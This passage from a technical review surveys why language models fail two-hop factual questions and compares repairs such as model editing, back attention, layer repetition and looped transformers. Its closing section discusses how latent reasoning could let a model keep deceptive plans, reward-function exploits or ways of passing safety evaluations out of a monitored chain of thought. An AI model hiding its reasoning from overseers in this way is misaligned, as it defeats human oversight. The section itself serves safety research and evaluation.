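minimise ‖ŴᵀK − V‖² subject to Ŵᵀk\* = v\*

where K and V hold inputs and outputs for ordinary text from Wikipedia. The edited layer now gives the one-hop output when it receives the two-hop input, and otherwise changes as little as possible. The researcher needs the second-hop question, which names the bridge, but not its answer.

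After the edit, LLaMA 2 7B ranked the right answer above its original wrong answer on 87.5% of the edited questions, up from 59.5%. The starting figure is high for questions the model had originally got wrong, probably in part because Li and colleagues identified the failures using full questions but made the edits using prompts for the model to complete. Memory injection raised the figure to 63.0%, while a Patchscopes-style patch, always from layer 12 into layer 4, lowered it to 53.0%.

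A model can rank the right answer above one wrong answer more easily than it can produce the right answer. On reworded versions of the edited questions, accuracy rose from 6.3% to only 18.3%. On questions with the same first hop but a different second one, it rose from 29.9% to 38.3%. In one case, an edit based on the nationality of the creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin also corrected the model's answer about where that creator, Edgar Allan Poe, died.

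This transfer suggests that the edit supplies some information about the bridge, but it may mostly supply the answer. By layer 18, attention in the one-hop run may already have retrieved Poe's nationality, and v\* would then contain it. The gains fit this explanation, since the right answer's probability rose by an average of 1,700% on the edited question and 799% on rewordings with the same answer, but only 127% on questions with a different second hop.

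CREME's main side effect is that it also makes the edited answer more likely on unrelated questions. In LLaMA 2 7B, the answer's probability on those questions rose by an average of 86%, from a starting level of only 0.3%. Memory injection did far worse on this test, with an increase of 2,672%, but in normal use nobody would inject a memory into an unrelated question. The test matters more for CREME because its edits are permanent and affect every later question.

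### Teaching a fact for use in both hops

CaKE is a knowledge-editing method, which means it changes what a trained model states as fact. It needs the new fact in advance, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, but not the questions people will later ask about it.

Yao, Fang and colleagues designed it after finding that older editing methods fail at two-hop questions in different ways. ROME and MEMIT change MLPs in early layers. If the edited fact is the second hop, the bridge may emerge above those layers, where the model then retrieves the old fact. WISE changes a late layer, so the edit doesn't affect a first hop that finishes earlier. This fits the results, in which ROME does better when the edited fact comes first in the question and WISE does better when it comes second.

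CaKE instead trains on examples that require the fact at different points in the computation. Besides plain statements that the person is a citizen of Japan, it uses two kinds of exercise:

- The prompt says that three people wear red, blue and green, with the edited person in green, and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can retrieve the new fact, so it practises the fact as a second hop.
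- The prompt says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks for the page that mentions the person's country. Here the new fact is the first hop, and the model has to use its result.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so these exercises don't reveal answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning then uses a technique called LoRA, which adjusts all the model's layers through a small set of added parameters.

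The tests use MQuAKE, whose questions have two to four hops and involve at least one edited fact. For the set of invented edits, the table gives accuracy on the single facts and then on the full questions.

| Method | Where it stores the edit | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Early layers | 86.8%, 17.6% | 75.4%, 10.7% |
| WISE | A late layer | 38.2%, 24.0% | 41.2%, 9.8% |
| IFMET | Early and late layers | 81.9%, 23.2% | 83.7%, 25.7% |
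| LoRA on plain statements | All layers | 66.0%, 27.6% | 35.1%, 24.9% |
| CaKE | All layers | 90.6%, 57.3% | 90.6%, 61.4% |

IFMET's result is a useful test of depth-local storage because the method writes a fact into both early and late layers. If a missing second copy were the only obstacle, this should solve most of the problem. IFMET beats ROME but still fails about three questions in four. Yao, Fang and colleagues had to write their own version of IFMET, which could have lowered its score, but the result agrees with the small-model evidence that the second copy must also work with the bridge entity in the form that reaches it.

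CaKE's advantage over LoRA trained on plain statements could come from the design of the exercises or from more varied practice with each fact. The advantage also shrinks from 30 percentage points in Llama 3 8B to 12 in the 70-billion-parameter version (65.4% against 53.2%).

CaKE seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. Llama 3 8B lost at most one percentage point on each of three general benchmarks and gained 0.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. ROME lowered the same model's score by 6.5 points on one of these benchmarks.

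### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

Back attention doesn't need to be given an entity at question time, but it must first be trained on questions with known answers. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou developed it from their finding that models often answer "Mozart's mother's spouse is" with the name of his mother, Maria.

The hidden states at "mother" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is", so the upper layers there prepare the answer "Maria" in both cases. In the second case, late extraction from those layers therefore strengthens Maria, the bridge entity, more than Leopold, the right answer.

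Activation patching supports this diagnosis. It shows that "mother" and similar words influence the output more when the model wrongly gives the bridge entity than when it answers correctly. In LLaMA 2 7B, these words accounted for 5.4% of the total influence in these failures and 1.7% in correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 18.0% and 5.0%.

With back attention, the model processes the prompt once in the normal way and keeps its hidden states. A lower layer then attends to states from higher layers, at any position it could normally see:

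back attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In ordinary attention, the queries Q, keys K and values V all come from the same layer. In back attention, Q comes from the lower layer, while K and V come from higher ones. The number of entries in each query vector is d. The model adds the result to the lower layer's input and runs the layers above it again. Unlike back-patching, which copies one state to a fixed place, back attention learns which positions and layers to read from. In the Mozart example, it learned to bring information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the end of the prompt.

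Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou added a mechanism called back attention to layer 6 of four models and trained only the new parameters, which amount to 0.002% of Llama 3 8B. They tested the models on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, yes/no questions from StrategyQA that require unstated steps, and three arithmetic tests.

| Model | Two-hop questions | StrategyQA | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP | MultiArith |
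|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8% | 65.1 → 86.2% | 72.7 → 97.0% | 55.7 → 69.3% | 21.1 → 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7% | 65.4 → 87.0% | 74.6 → 98.5% | 56.0 → 70.7% | 30.0 → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0% | 62.0 → 86.3% | 49.3 → 92.9% | 44.3 → 62.0% | 15.0 → 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1% | 71.5 → 87.8% | 51.9 → 87.4% | 63.0 → 71.7% | 26.1 → 47.2% |

Accuracy on two-hop questions rose by more than 30 percentage points in all four models, and the version published in November 2025 reports improvements in a fifth. But the baseline models had no training on the tasks. Fine-tuning also teaches a model what kind of answer to give, which may explain much of the jump on MultiArith. A fairer control would train the same number of parameters without letting any lower layer receive input from a higher one.

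A second control would run the layers twice without back attention. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou trained small models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model scored 83.8% and a two-layer model scored 92.5%. A one-layer model with back attention scored 93.8% with 57% of the two-layer model's parameters. But that model also used its single layer twice, so the extra pass alone might have produced some of the gain.

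### Repeating layers without retraining

If a second pass is enough, one could rerun some of a trained model's layers. This requires choosing which layers to repeat, but not specifying an entity or training the model further. If facts are stored at particular depths, rerunning layers could help with two-hop questions, provided that the repeated layers hold the second fact.

Repeating layers without any other change can easily do harm. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran blocks of layers three times in Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell for every choice of first and last layer, in some cases almost to chance. They suspect that repetition produces hidden states unlike those the later layers received in training.

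Their remedy is to smooth the result. In the version that worked most reliably, the model averages the block's normal output, h₀, with the outputs of the extra passes:

smoothed state after t extra passes = (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₜ) / (t + 1)

The average stays closer to the later layers' usual input, but it also dilutes whatever the extra passes compute. Lys and colleagues raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WinoGrande from 68.8% to 69.5%, but they repeated the layers that had given the best results on that same test. With the layers fixed, the score on GSM8K rose from 25.0% to 26.0%. Both gains are smaller than one standard error. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Random noise of the same size didn't help, so the gains may reflect useful computation, but they are much too small to suggest that this method would fix a failure as common as the two-hop failure.

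Plain repetition did better in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) repeated every possible block of layers once and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Repeating layers 18–22 gave the highest accuracy, above that of the normal model. Repeating blocks that crossed layer 6 made accuracy collapse.

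Layers 18–22 may be too high to help a second hop. Shi found that in Qwen3-8B, a bridge entity had to be inserted at layers 6–12 to be useful. If the second lookup depends on layers soon after those, repeating layers 18–22 would miss them. To test this, one would only need to run the model on two-hop questions with different blocks repeated.

Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for the best combination of skipped and repeated layers for each question separately. On the easiest of five levels of maths problems, Qwen3-8B normally answered 48% correctly. For 88% of the problems, the search found at least one combination that gave the right answer. Choosing that combination requires knowing the answer, as does choosing the best pair in back-patching. One combination chosen in advance and applied to every question scored 48%, the same as the normal model.

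They then trained a small network to choose a combination of layers from the question alone. In all six models they tested, the network always ranked the normal layer order first. A similar network in an earlier system, PoLar, had seemed to improve accuracy, but Westerhoff and colleagues traced that gain to answers being in the required format. When a successful combination made two or more changes, undoing one of them brought back the error in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. These results are for maths, but they suggest that back-patching layers may also be hard to choose in advance.

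Even a repeat that works may not be worth its cost. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, point out that running m of a model's N layers a second time multiplies the cost of every token by about

(N + m) / N

Looping a model's layers adds computation. Repeating 9 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, for example, adds 25% per token. A looped model is therefore compared with the same model given identical training but no loop, and then with the best other use of the same computation, such as a longer answer.

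Without retraining, the loop raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder maths problems. Neither gain was statistically significant. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on the harder problems and took about a third longer than the looped model.

Sukthanker and Cameron also added loops during fine-tuning. Only their smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both comparisons. The loop raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3%, but making the unlooped model stop reasoning and answer before it ran out of tokens raised accuracy to about 54% with no extra compute. When both versions had that change, the looped model was still more accurate with equal compute, at 57.3% to 54.8%. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing from a loop. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that adding a loop to a trained model is worthwhile only when the model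 is small and cannot be made larger, for example because it has to fit on a phone. This conclusion does not cover models that learn to loop during pretraining.

### Writing the step out instead

With chain-of-thought prompting, no one has to specify the bridge entity or choose layers in advance, because the model finds the bridge entity itself and writes it down.

| Repair | Needed in advance | Extra computation for each question | Tested on two-hop questions |
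|---|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Bridge entity, layer and strength | Almost none | Yes |
| CREME | Bridge entity, in the second-hop question | None after the edit | Yes |
| CaKE | The new fact | None after training | Yes, along with longer ones |
| Back attention | Training questions and answers | Most of a second pass over the prompt | Yes |
| Repeating layers | Which layers to repeat | The repeated layers, for every token | No |
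| Chain of thought | Nothing | One pass for each written token | Yes |

Chain of thought also appears far more accurate than the other repairs, though the results come from different models and question sets. In Yang and colleagues' test with few shortcuts, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 7.6% to 92.8%. Back attention's best two-hop score is 47.8%, and CREME reached 18.3% on reworded questions. Patching beat chain of thought in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' test of Vicuna, but that comparison was small and uneven.

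Latent repairs don't always take less computation than writing out the intermediate step. Writing "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is" takes roughly a dozen tokens, however long the prompt is. Back attention at layer 6 of a 32-layer model runs 26 of the layers again, which takes about as much computation as processing 8 more tokens for a 10-token question, or about 800 more for a 1,000-token prompt. Back attention can still be faster, because a model processes all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write new tokens one at a time.

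A latent repair would therefore be useful when an answer has to start immediately, as in live speech, or when a system makes millions of very short decisions. It could also help within a chain of thought. Models don't write down every fact they use, so a model that reliably combines two facts per step needs fewer steps and is less likely to go wrong between them. Yao, Fang and colleagues note that written steps can themselves be inconsistent. The disadvantage of a latent repair is that people can't read and check the bridge entity as they could if it were written down.

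The need is greatest for edited facts, because a model writes out a step only if it detects that one is needed. Suppose an edit adds the fact that a customer has moved to Japan, and a user then asks the model to draft an email proposing a time for a call. To propose a good time, the model must combine the customer's new country with its time zone, even though the user hasn't asked a two-hop question. CaKE is designed for this kind of use, but its tests use direct questions about the combined fact.

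## Have the diagnoses changed how models are built or trained?

The repairs so far all start from an already-trained model. If two-hop failures come from how layers store facts, researchers could instead build a model that stores them differently. Several groups have done so, and they differ in how much they credit the two-hop diagnoses.

The two-hop research has shaped the design of small experimental models, but none of the released models discussed below is documented as being based on it. A diagnosis has the least influence when researchers only cite it as a reason to study an existing design. It has more when an experiment on a model's internals determines what they change, and it would have the most if a developer adopted the resulting design in a released model.

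The diagnoses influenced two of the repairs already described. Yao, Fang and colleagues devised CaKE's exercises, and Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou devised back attention, after tracing failures inside models. The diagnoses also influenced two training changes that Balesni and colleagues tried, which concerned the storage order of facts and the bridge entity, but neither worked.

### Why running the same layers twice should help

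Most of the new designs are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times:

state after the next pass = f(state after this pass)

Here f is the whole block, with the same parameters on every pass. The eight-layer model from earlier stored "Lennon's spouse is Ono" in layers 1–4 but identified Lennon only at layer 5. If it instead had four layers and ran them twice, the first pass would identify Lennon, and the second would run that result through the layers that store the fact about his spouse. The computation would still be eight layers deep, but the model would need only one stored copy of the fact.

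A loop should also help if the first hop is late, because a bridge entity that appears at the end of one pass is available throughout the next. Success with a loop therefore doesn't show whether late resolution or depth-local storage caused the original failure.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that shared layers raised accuracy on out-of-distribution composition, where their ordinary model had scored zero. Training was slow, however, and Fu, Guo and colleagues cite this inefficiency in *DiscoLoop* (2026) as one reason to look for a better design.

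### Practice for the upper layers, or shared layers

Zhang and colleagues derived two remedies from their diagnosis that learning single facts does not train the upper layers to look up a fact from a bridge entity.

Their first remedy supplies this practice by training only layers 5–8, after normal training, on the facts that the model had seen singly. These layers received hidden states for the entity and the relation instead of words, as they would in the middle of a two-hop question. In the running example, they would receive states for Lennon and "spouse" and learn to answer Ono. This extra training contained no two-hop questions, yet it substantially raised accuracy on the two-hop questions that the model had always failed. It is less attractive as a way to build models because it adds a training stage and requires preparing hidden states for the facts.

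The second remedy shares parameters between the bottom four layers and the top four. Zhang and colleagues tried it in a GPT-style and a Llama-style model, on invented facts and on English sentences about real facts from Wikidata. In the table, an unpractised fact is one the model saw only in isolation during training.

| Model and facts | First fact unpractised | Second fact unpractised | Both unpractised |
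|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The ordinary GPT-style model scored almost 0% in the last two columns on the invented facts, so sharing layers removes most of the failure there. It works less well in the Llama-style model and on real facts.

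The last column is lower than the other two would suggest. If unpractised first and second facts caused errors independently, the Llama-style model should correctly answer about 82% of the invented questions when both facts are unpractised (0.99 × 0.83), but it answers 54%. Perhaps an unpractised first fact produces a slightly irregular representation of the bridge entity, which the model can use for a familiar second lookup but not for an unfamiliar one.

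Zhang and colleagues believe that sharing works because it forces the model to represent a bridge entity much as it represents a name in the prompt. With sharing, the cosine similarity between the bridge's state at layer 5 and the same entity's state at layer 1 rose from about zero to 0.81. Part of that rise follows from the sharing itself, since layers 1 and 5 are now the same layer. A fairer comparison is between the bridge's state just before the second pass and the entity's embedding, the vector that represents its name when it first enters the model. That similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.68.

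### A late first hop in a small model

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) begin *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They cite Biran and colleagues and Wang and colleagues to explain why models fail it, and present looping as the solution. They took their plain loop design from earlier work, so the diagnosis gave them a reason to study the design but didn't determine it.

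They used an invented world the same size as Wang and colleagues' and ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the model failed completely at out-of-distribution composition. With two, it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the training data). With four, it needed only about 2,000 epochs and less wall-clock time. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the four-layer block run twice, never scored above zero.

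In that ordinary model, Kohli and colleagues could read the bridge entity by about layer 5 for practised facts. For facts the model had seen only on their own, they couldn't read it until layer 7 of 8, and they could never read the answer. They conclude that the first hop produced the bridge entity too late for the model to use it.

Wang and colleagues had found the bridge at layer 5 on the same kind of question in a very similar model. Training length might explain the disagreement, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments, bridges reached through such facts took on their usual form only late in training. Even an earlier bridge might not have been enough. Kohli and colleagues also say that nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store the second fact, which is the problem of depth-local storage. The ordinary model may have had both a late bridge and depth-local storage, and a loop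 addresses both.

The looped models could also follow chains longer than any in their training, though they struggled to do so without extra passes at test time. Kohli and colleagues started training with two hops and added a hop each time a model reached 95% accuracy. A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight passes learned up to 16. With extra passes at test time, the first could answer chains of up to 17 hops and the second up to 24.

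Extra passes help only up to a point. As the number of passes increases, the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative grows, peaks, and then shrinks, and the model may eventually get the question wrong. This effect is known as overthinking. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline.

The first version of this experiment seemed to give a far better result. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then patched hidden states in a 60-hop question and found that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. Several entities could lead to the same next entity, so chains from different starting points tended to merge, and a model could guess the end without following the beginning. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by rebuilding the world so that no relation links two entities to the same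 one. The limits of 17 and 24 hops come from the rebuilt version.

Looped models also proved hard to train reliably. The main results depend on initializing the block so that it leaves its input unchanged. With ordinary starting values, some of five runs of the same five-pass model improved with extra passes, while others got worse.

### Giving the second pass a clean bridge

Fu and colleagues cite depth-local storage as the reason to loop a model's layers, then ask why a plain loop still fails. They trained a plain looped model on two separate invented worlds, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relations. The training data included all 10,000 single facts from both worlds, but its 10,000 two-hop questions all came from world A. After 3,000 epochs, the model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about world A and only 8.3% of those about world B.

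After one pass, the model could already recall every fact, so the block contained everything the second hop needed. In both worlds, the logit lens also gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 before the second pass began, so the bridge wasn't late.

The block is used to the clean embeddings it reads on the first pass, but on the second pass it reads hidden states, which match those embeddings poorly. The bridge's hidden state had a cosine similarity to its embedding of only 0.33 in world A and 0.27 in world B. World B's entities had never served as bridges in training, so nothing had pushed the model to make their hidden states more like embeddings.

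Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the model. Between the two passes, at the position of the first relation, they took the entity that the logit lens ranked highest and mixed its embedding into the hidden state:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the top-ranked entity

With α at 0.1, accuracy on world B rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, an equal mixture, accuracy on both worlds came close to 100%.

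This is much better evidence than a back-patching score based on best-pair selection. Fu and colleagues used the same α for every question, and the entity came from the model's own computation, so they didn't have to supply the bridge or the answer. They tried several values of α, but picking the best one is very unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy from 8% to nearly 100%. They also had to know which position held the bridge, which is easy when every question has the same three-token format.

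The bridge entity returns to the first layer as an embedding, as it does in a chain of thought, but here the model doesn't have to write anything.

The DiscoLoop architecture makes this step part of the model and applies it at every position. If H stands for the hidden states after a pass, the input to the next pass is:

H̃ = H + α ⊙ RMSNorm(Φ(H)), where Φ(h) = Σ p_v(h) W_v

For each hidden state h, p_v(h) is the probability that the model's output step would assign to token v, and W_v is that token's embedding. Φ(h) is the average of these embeddings, weighted by probability. If Lennon has a probability of 90%, the average is mostly Lennon's embedding. RMSNorm rescales the result, and α sets how strongly to add it at each position. The original hidden state stays in the sum, so the model doesn't lose information that no single word expresses. Researchers can fix α or train it, which adds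 only one vector and one number.

The next table gives approximate final accuracies. The unlooped model has a separate set of layers for each pass, so it does as much computation as the looped ones and has more parameters. In the English version, questions either follow the order of the hops ("Finley's teacher's wife is") or reverse it ("Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?").

| Design | Symbols, world A | Symbols, world B | English, world A | English, world B |
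|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | Under 20% | 0% | 20–40% | 0% |
| Plain loop | 70% | Under 10% | 90% | Fails, worst when reversed |
| DiscoLoop | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

DiscoLoop also learned faster, passing 80% on both symbolic tests at around epoch 500. On three-hop questions about world B, it had substantial success, while the other two designs failed completely.

Balesni and colleagues' unsuccessful training signal had a similar aim. One version rewarded Llama for making its layer-10 state resemble the bridge entity's embedding. DiscoLoop constructs the embedding from whatever entity the model has found, so the model doesn't have to learn to produce that resemblance. It also passes the embedding to layers that already read embeddings on the first pass, whereas layer 11 of Llama normally receives quite different input.

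Plain looping scored 84% in Zhang and colleagues' GPT-style model but 8.3% here, although in both tests the model had seen the two facts only singly. Zhang and colleagues' test is easier. They used a single world with 20 facts per entity and kept only 5% of the facts, or about one per entity, out of two-hop training. The model had therefore usually practised using the bridge entity to look up other facts. In world B, it had never practised using the bridge entities this way. Zhang and colleagues also trained on about seven two-hop questions for each practised fact, compared with two in world A. Wang and colleagues found that a higher ratio speeds up learning, so the lower ratio may help explain why the plain loop reached only 71% even in world A.

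Together, the two studies suggest that plain looping lets a model use an unpractised fact about a practised bridge entity, but that the model needs something more, such as DiscoLoop's embeddings, when the bridge entity is entirely unpractised.

Fu and colleagues then tried DiscoLoop on ordinary text. They trained three 440-million-parameter models, each with 24 layers run four times, on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages and mathematics. On average across seven standard benchmarks, the plain loop scored 49.3 and DiscoLoop 50.5. PonderLM, an existing design that passes on only embeddings, not the hidden state, scored 49.8. DiscoLoop was best or tied for best on six of the seven benchmarks, and beat the plain loop by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three of them.

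The 1.2-point gain shows that the extra channel does no obvious harm in ordinary pretraining, and perhaps helps a little. Each design was trained only once, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain with a different random start. The comparison also included no unlooped model, so it doesn't show whether looping was worthwhile. The benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, common sense and reading, and none isolates two-hop recall. The large effect in the invented worlds may be rare in real text, where most entities have already appeared in many roles.

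### Do looped models use the bridge they find?

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, tested whether a looped model follows the chain it appears to follow. They took a model that Kohli and colleagues had released, which runs its four layers six times, and gave it ten-hop questions. At the start of a pass, they located the latest entity that the model had clearly identified and replaced part of its hidden state with the matching part from another question:

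new state = old state + P(other question's state − old state)

P keeps only the directions that distinguish one entity from another, so the rest of the hidden state stays the same. The other question had reached a different entity, but its remaining relations were the same. If the model uses the entity, it should now give the answer that follows from the replacement entity.

It did so in 79–97% of cases when the replacement came before any of passes 2–5. Changes of equal size in random directions produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. These controls rule out disturbance as the main explanation and show that the state for an entity works much the same however the model reached it. Back-patching on factual questions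 still lacks such controls.

The experiment also shows that a looped model can perform more than one hop per pass. One pass after the replacement, the next two entities in the chain had changed to match it in 81–98% of cases, and the third in 31–71%. A four-layer pass can perform two or more hops only if several of its layers can look up facts. A looped model can therefore still store facts at more than one depth, even if it no longer has to.

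In a separate experiment, Massoli and colleagues measured how soon looped models recall single facts. They trained models on biographies of invented people, and each model ran its 11 layers four or eight times. Facts in the four-pass model became almost fully readable after about two passes when there were 20,000 people, but took nearly four passes when there were 100,000. The model's final recall was just as good with the larger set. A first hop may come late partly because the model has a lot to remember.

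The delay also depends on training. These models had learned only from errors in their final output. When Massoli and colleagues instead trained them on the output of every pass, with a small adjustment for reading each one, facts became readable after the first pass in all eight settings, with almost no change in final recall. This might prevent late resolution, but they used it only on single facts. An early bridge could still take a form the second hop can't use, like the readable bridges in Fu and colleagues' plain loop.

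### Where the larger looped models came from

A looped model isn't necessarily a response to two-hop failures. The Universal Transformer, which repeats its layers, dates from 2019, at least five years before the late-resolution diagnosis. According to *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), the original aim was to let a model compute more deeply without adding parameters.

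Interest revived in 2025 for related reasons. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues for loops on the grounds that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, whether the added layers are new or repeated. It also compares each pass through the loop to an unwritten step in a chain of thought. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens, with the stated aim of letting a model spend more computation on a problem without writing more text.

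Ouro comes closest to adoption by a large developer. A team from ByteDance and several universities trained two Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens and released them publicly (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their layers four times, and perform about as well as ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The two main reasons Zhu and colleagues give for the design are that it gets more ability out of a fixed number of parameters and lets the model stop early on easy inputs.

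Zhu and colleagues chose looping for other reasons and discuss combining facts later in their paper, when they try to explain why looping works. In small test models, looping didn't increase how much a model could store, which was about 2 bits per parameter with or without it, but it did help the model use what it had stored. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a model with three layers run four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for one with twelve separate layers. Models with more passes also learned three-hop questions from fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each pass lets the model return to the same stored knowledge, which is essentially the argument from depth-local storage.

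The two lines of research had some contact. Zhu and colleagues thank Yuekun Yao, who led *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, for discussing their multi-hop test. That test holds back questions, not facts, so it doesn't measure out-of-distribution composition. Influence in the other direction is clearer, since Fu and colleagues based their 440-million-parameter models on Ouro's architecture.

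Ouro is even trained on the output of every pass. In Massoli and colleagues' experiments, a similar change made facts readable earlier, but Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro this way so that it could stop after any pass. A design can therefore match the fix that follows from a two-hop diagnosis without being based on that diagnosis.

Looping has costs that could put developers off, even if it solved two-hop failures. Kapl and colleagues trained models of equal depth on the same data. These are some of their results for 24-layer computations in the 1.7-billion-parameter configuration:

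| Design | Separate layers | Questions answered from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 4 layers run 6 times | 4 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| 12 layers run twice | 12 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| 4 middle layers run 4 times, with 4 others at each end | 12 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Grown by copying middle layers | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

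The looped models store fewer facts because they have fewer parameters. Two of them do better on the reasoning exercises, such as copying words and tracking a variable's value. Looping usually helps when the number of separate layers is held equal, so its value depends on whether memory or computation is scarcer.

The model in the last row starts shallow and becomes deeper during training by copying its middle layers, and the copies can then change independently. This model needed about 80% of the ordinary model's training computation and did best on all three measures. Copying a layer also copies whatever facts it holds, so this method might supply the second copy of those facts that an ordinary model lacks. However, none of the 22 benchmarks isolates two-hop recall, and the method's original purpose was to reduce training computation.

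Ouro's accuracy can also fall when it runs more passes than it did in training, so developers can't simply add passes when a question needs more hops. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falls from 67.5% with the four passes used in training to 64.5% with eight. The larger model, after further training to reason in writing, drops from 50.3% to 24.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition.

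None of these papers reports that a developer chose a released model's architecture to fix two-hop failures. A developer might have done so without publishing its reasons, particularly if the model's design is secret.

### What better latent reasoning means for monitoring

A model that combines facts more reliably without writing them down may be harder to oversee. Balesni and colleagues explain that people can read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, but that this works well only if the model has to write its reasoning down. If models couldn't combine even two facts internally, one could reasonably hope that complicated harmful plans would also have to appear in writing. Looped models weaken that hope because they can follow a dozen or more hops internally, even if only in a small invented world. Geiping and colleagues list as an advantage that their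 model may capture reasoning that is hard to express in words, but this is a disadvantage for anyone who relies on reading the chain of thought.

The same studies also test latent composition, the ability that causes the concern. Their tests show how much a model can do without writing, and a developer could run them before deciding how far to trust a chain of thought. Some of the research may also provide other ways to check a model. In the small looped models, researchers could read each bridge entity, and Massoli and colleagues could change the answer by replacing the entity.

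Zhu and colleagues propose a practical version, in which a safety filter checks the output of an early pass before the user sees anything. This works only if early outputs resemble the final one. In one of their own tests, Ouro judged whether pairs of questions had the same meaning. Its answers after the second and fourth passes matched for only 36.1% of 1,000 pairs, while random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. Zhu and colleagues present these changes as evidence that the later passes do real computation, which is plausible. But the changes also mean that an early pass can be a poor guide to the final answer.

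Reading the intermediate steps may be harder in larger models. Kohli and colleagues' models have one token for each entity, so researchers know what to look for. Kohli and colleagues note that when other researchers applied the logit lens to Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model, they found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning, and their readings were inconsistent across layers. In a different study of the same model, researchers could distinguish the internal computations that led to correct answers from those that led to wrong ones. That might be enough to flag a suspicious answer, but it wouldn't tell an overseer what the model had been reasoning about.

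Balesni and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from two-hop questions, whether models pass or fail them. A model looking for flaws in its reward function, or working out how to pass a safety evaluation, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where they are easier to combine, so failure on trivia would be little reassurance. They recommend giving models whole tasks that involve hidden misbehaviour and checking whether another model reading the chain of thought can catch it. Researchers could use the same test to compare a looped model with an ordinary one of similar ability.
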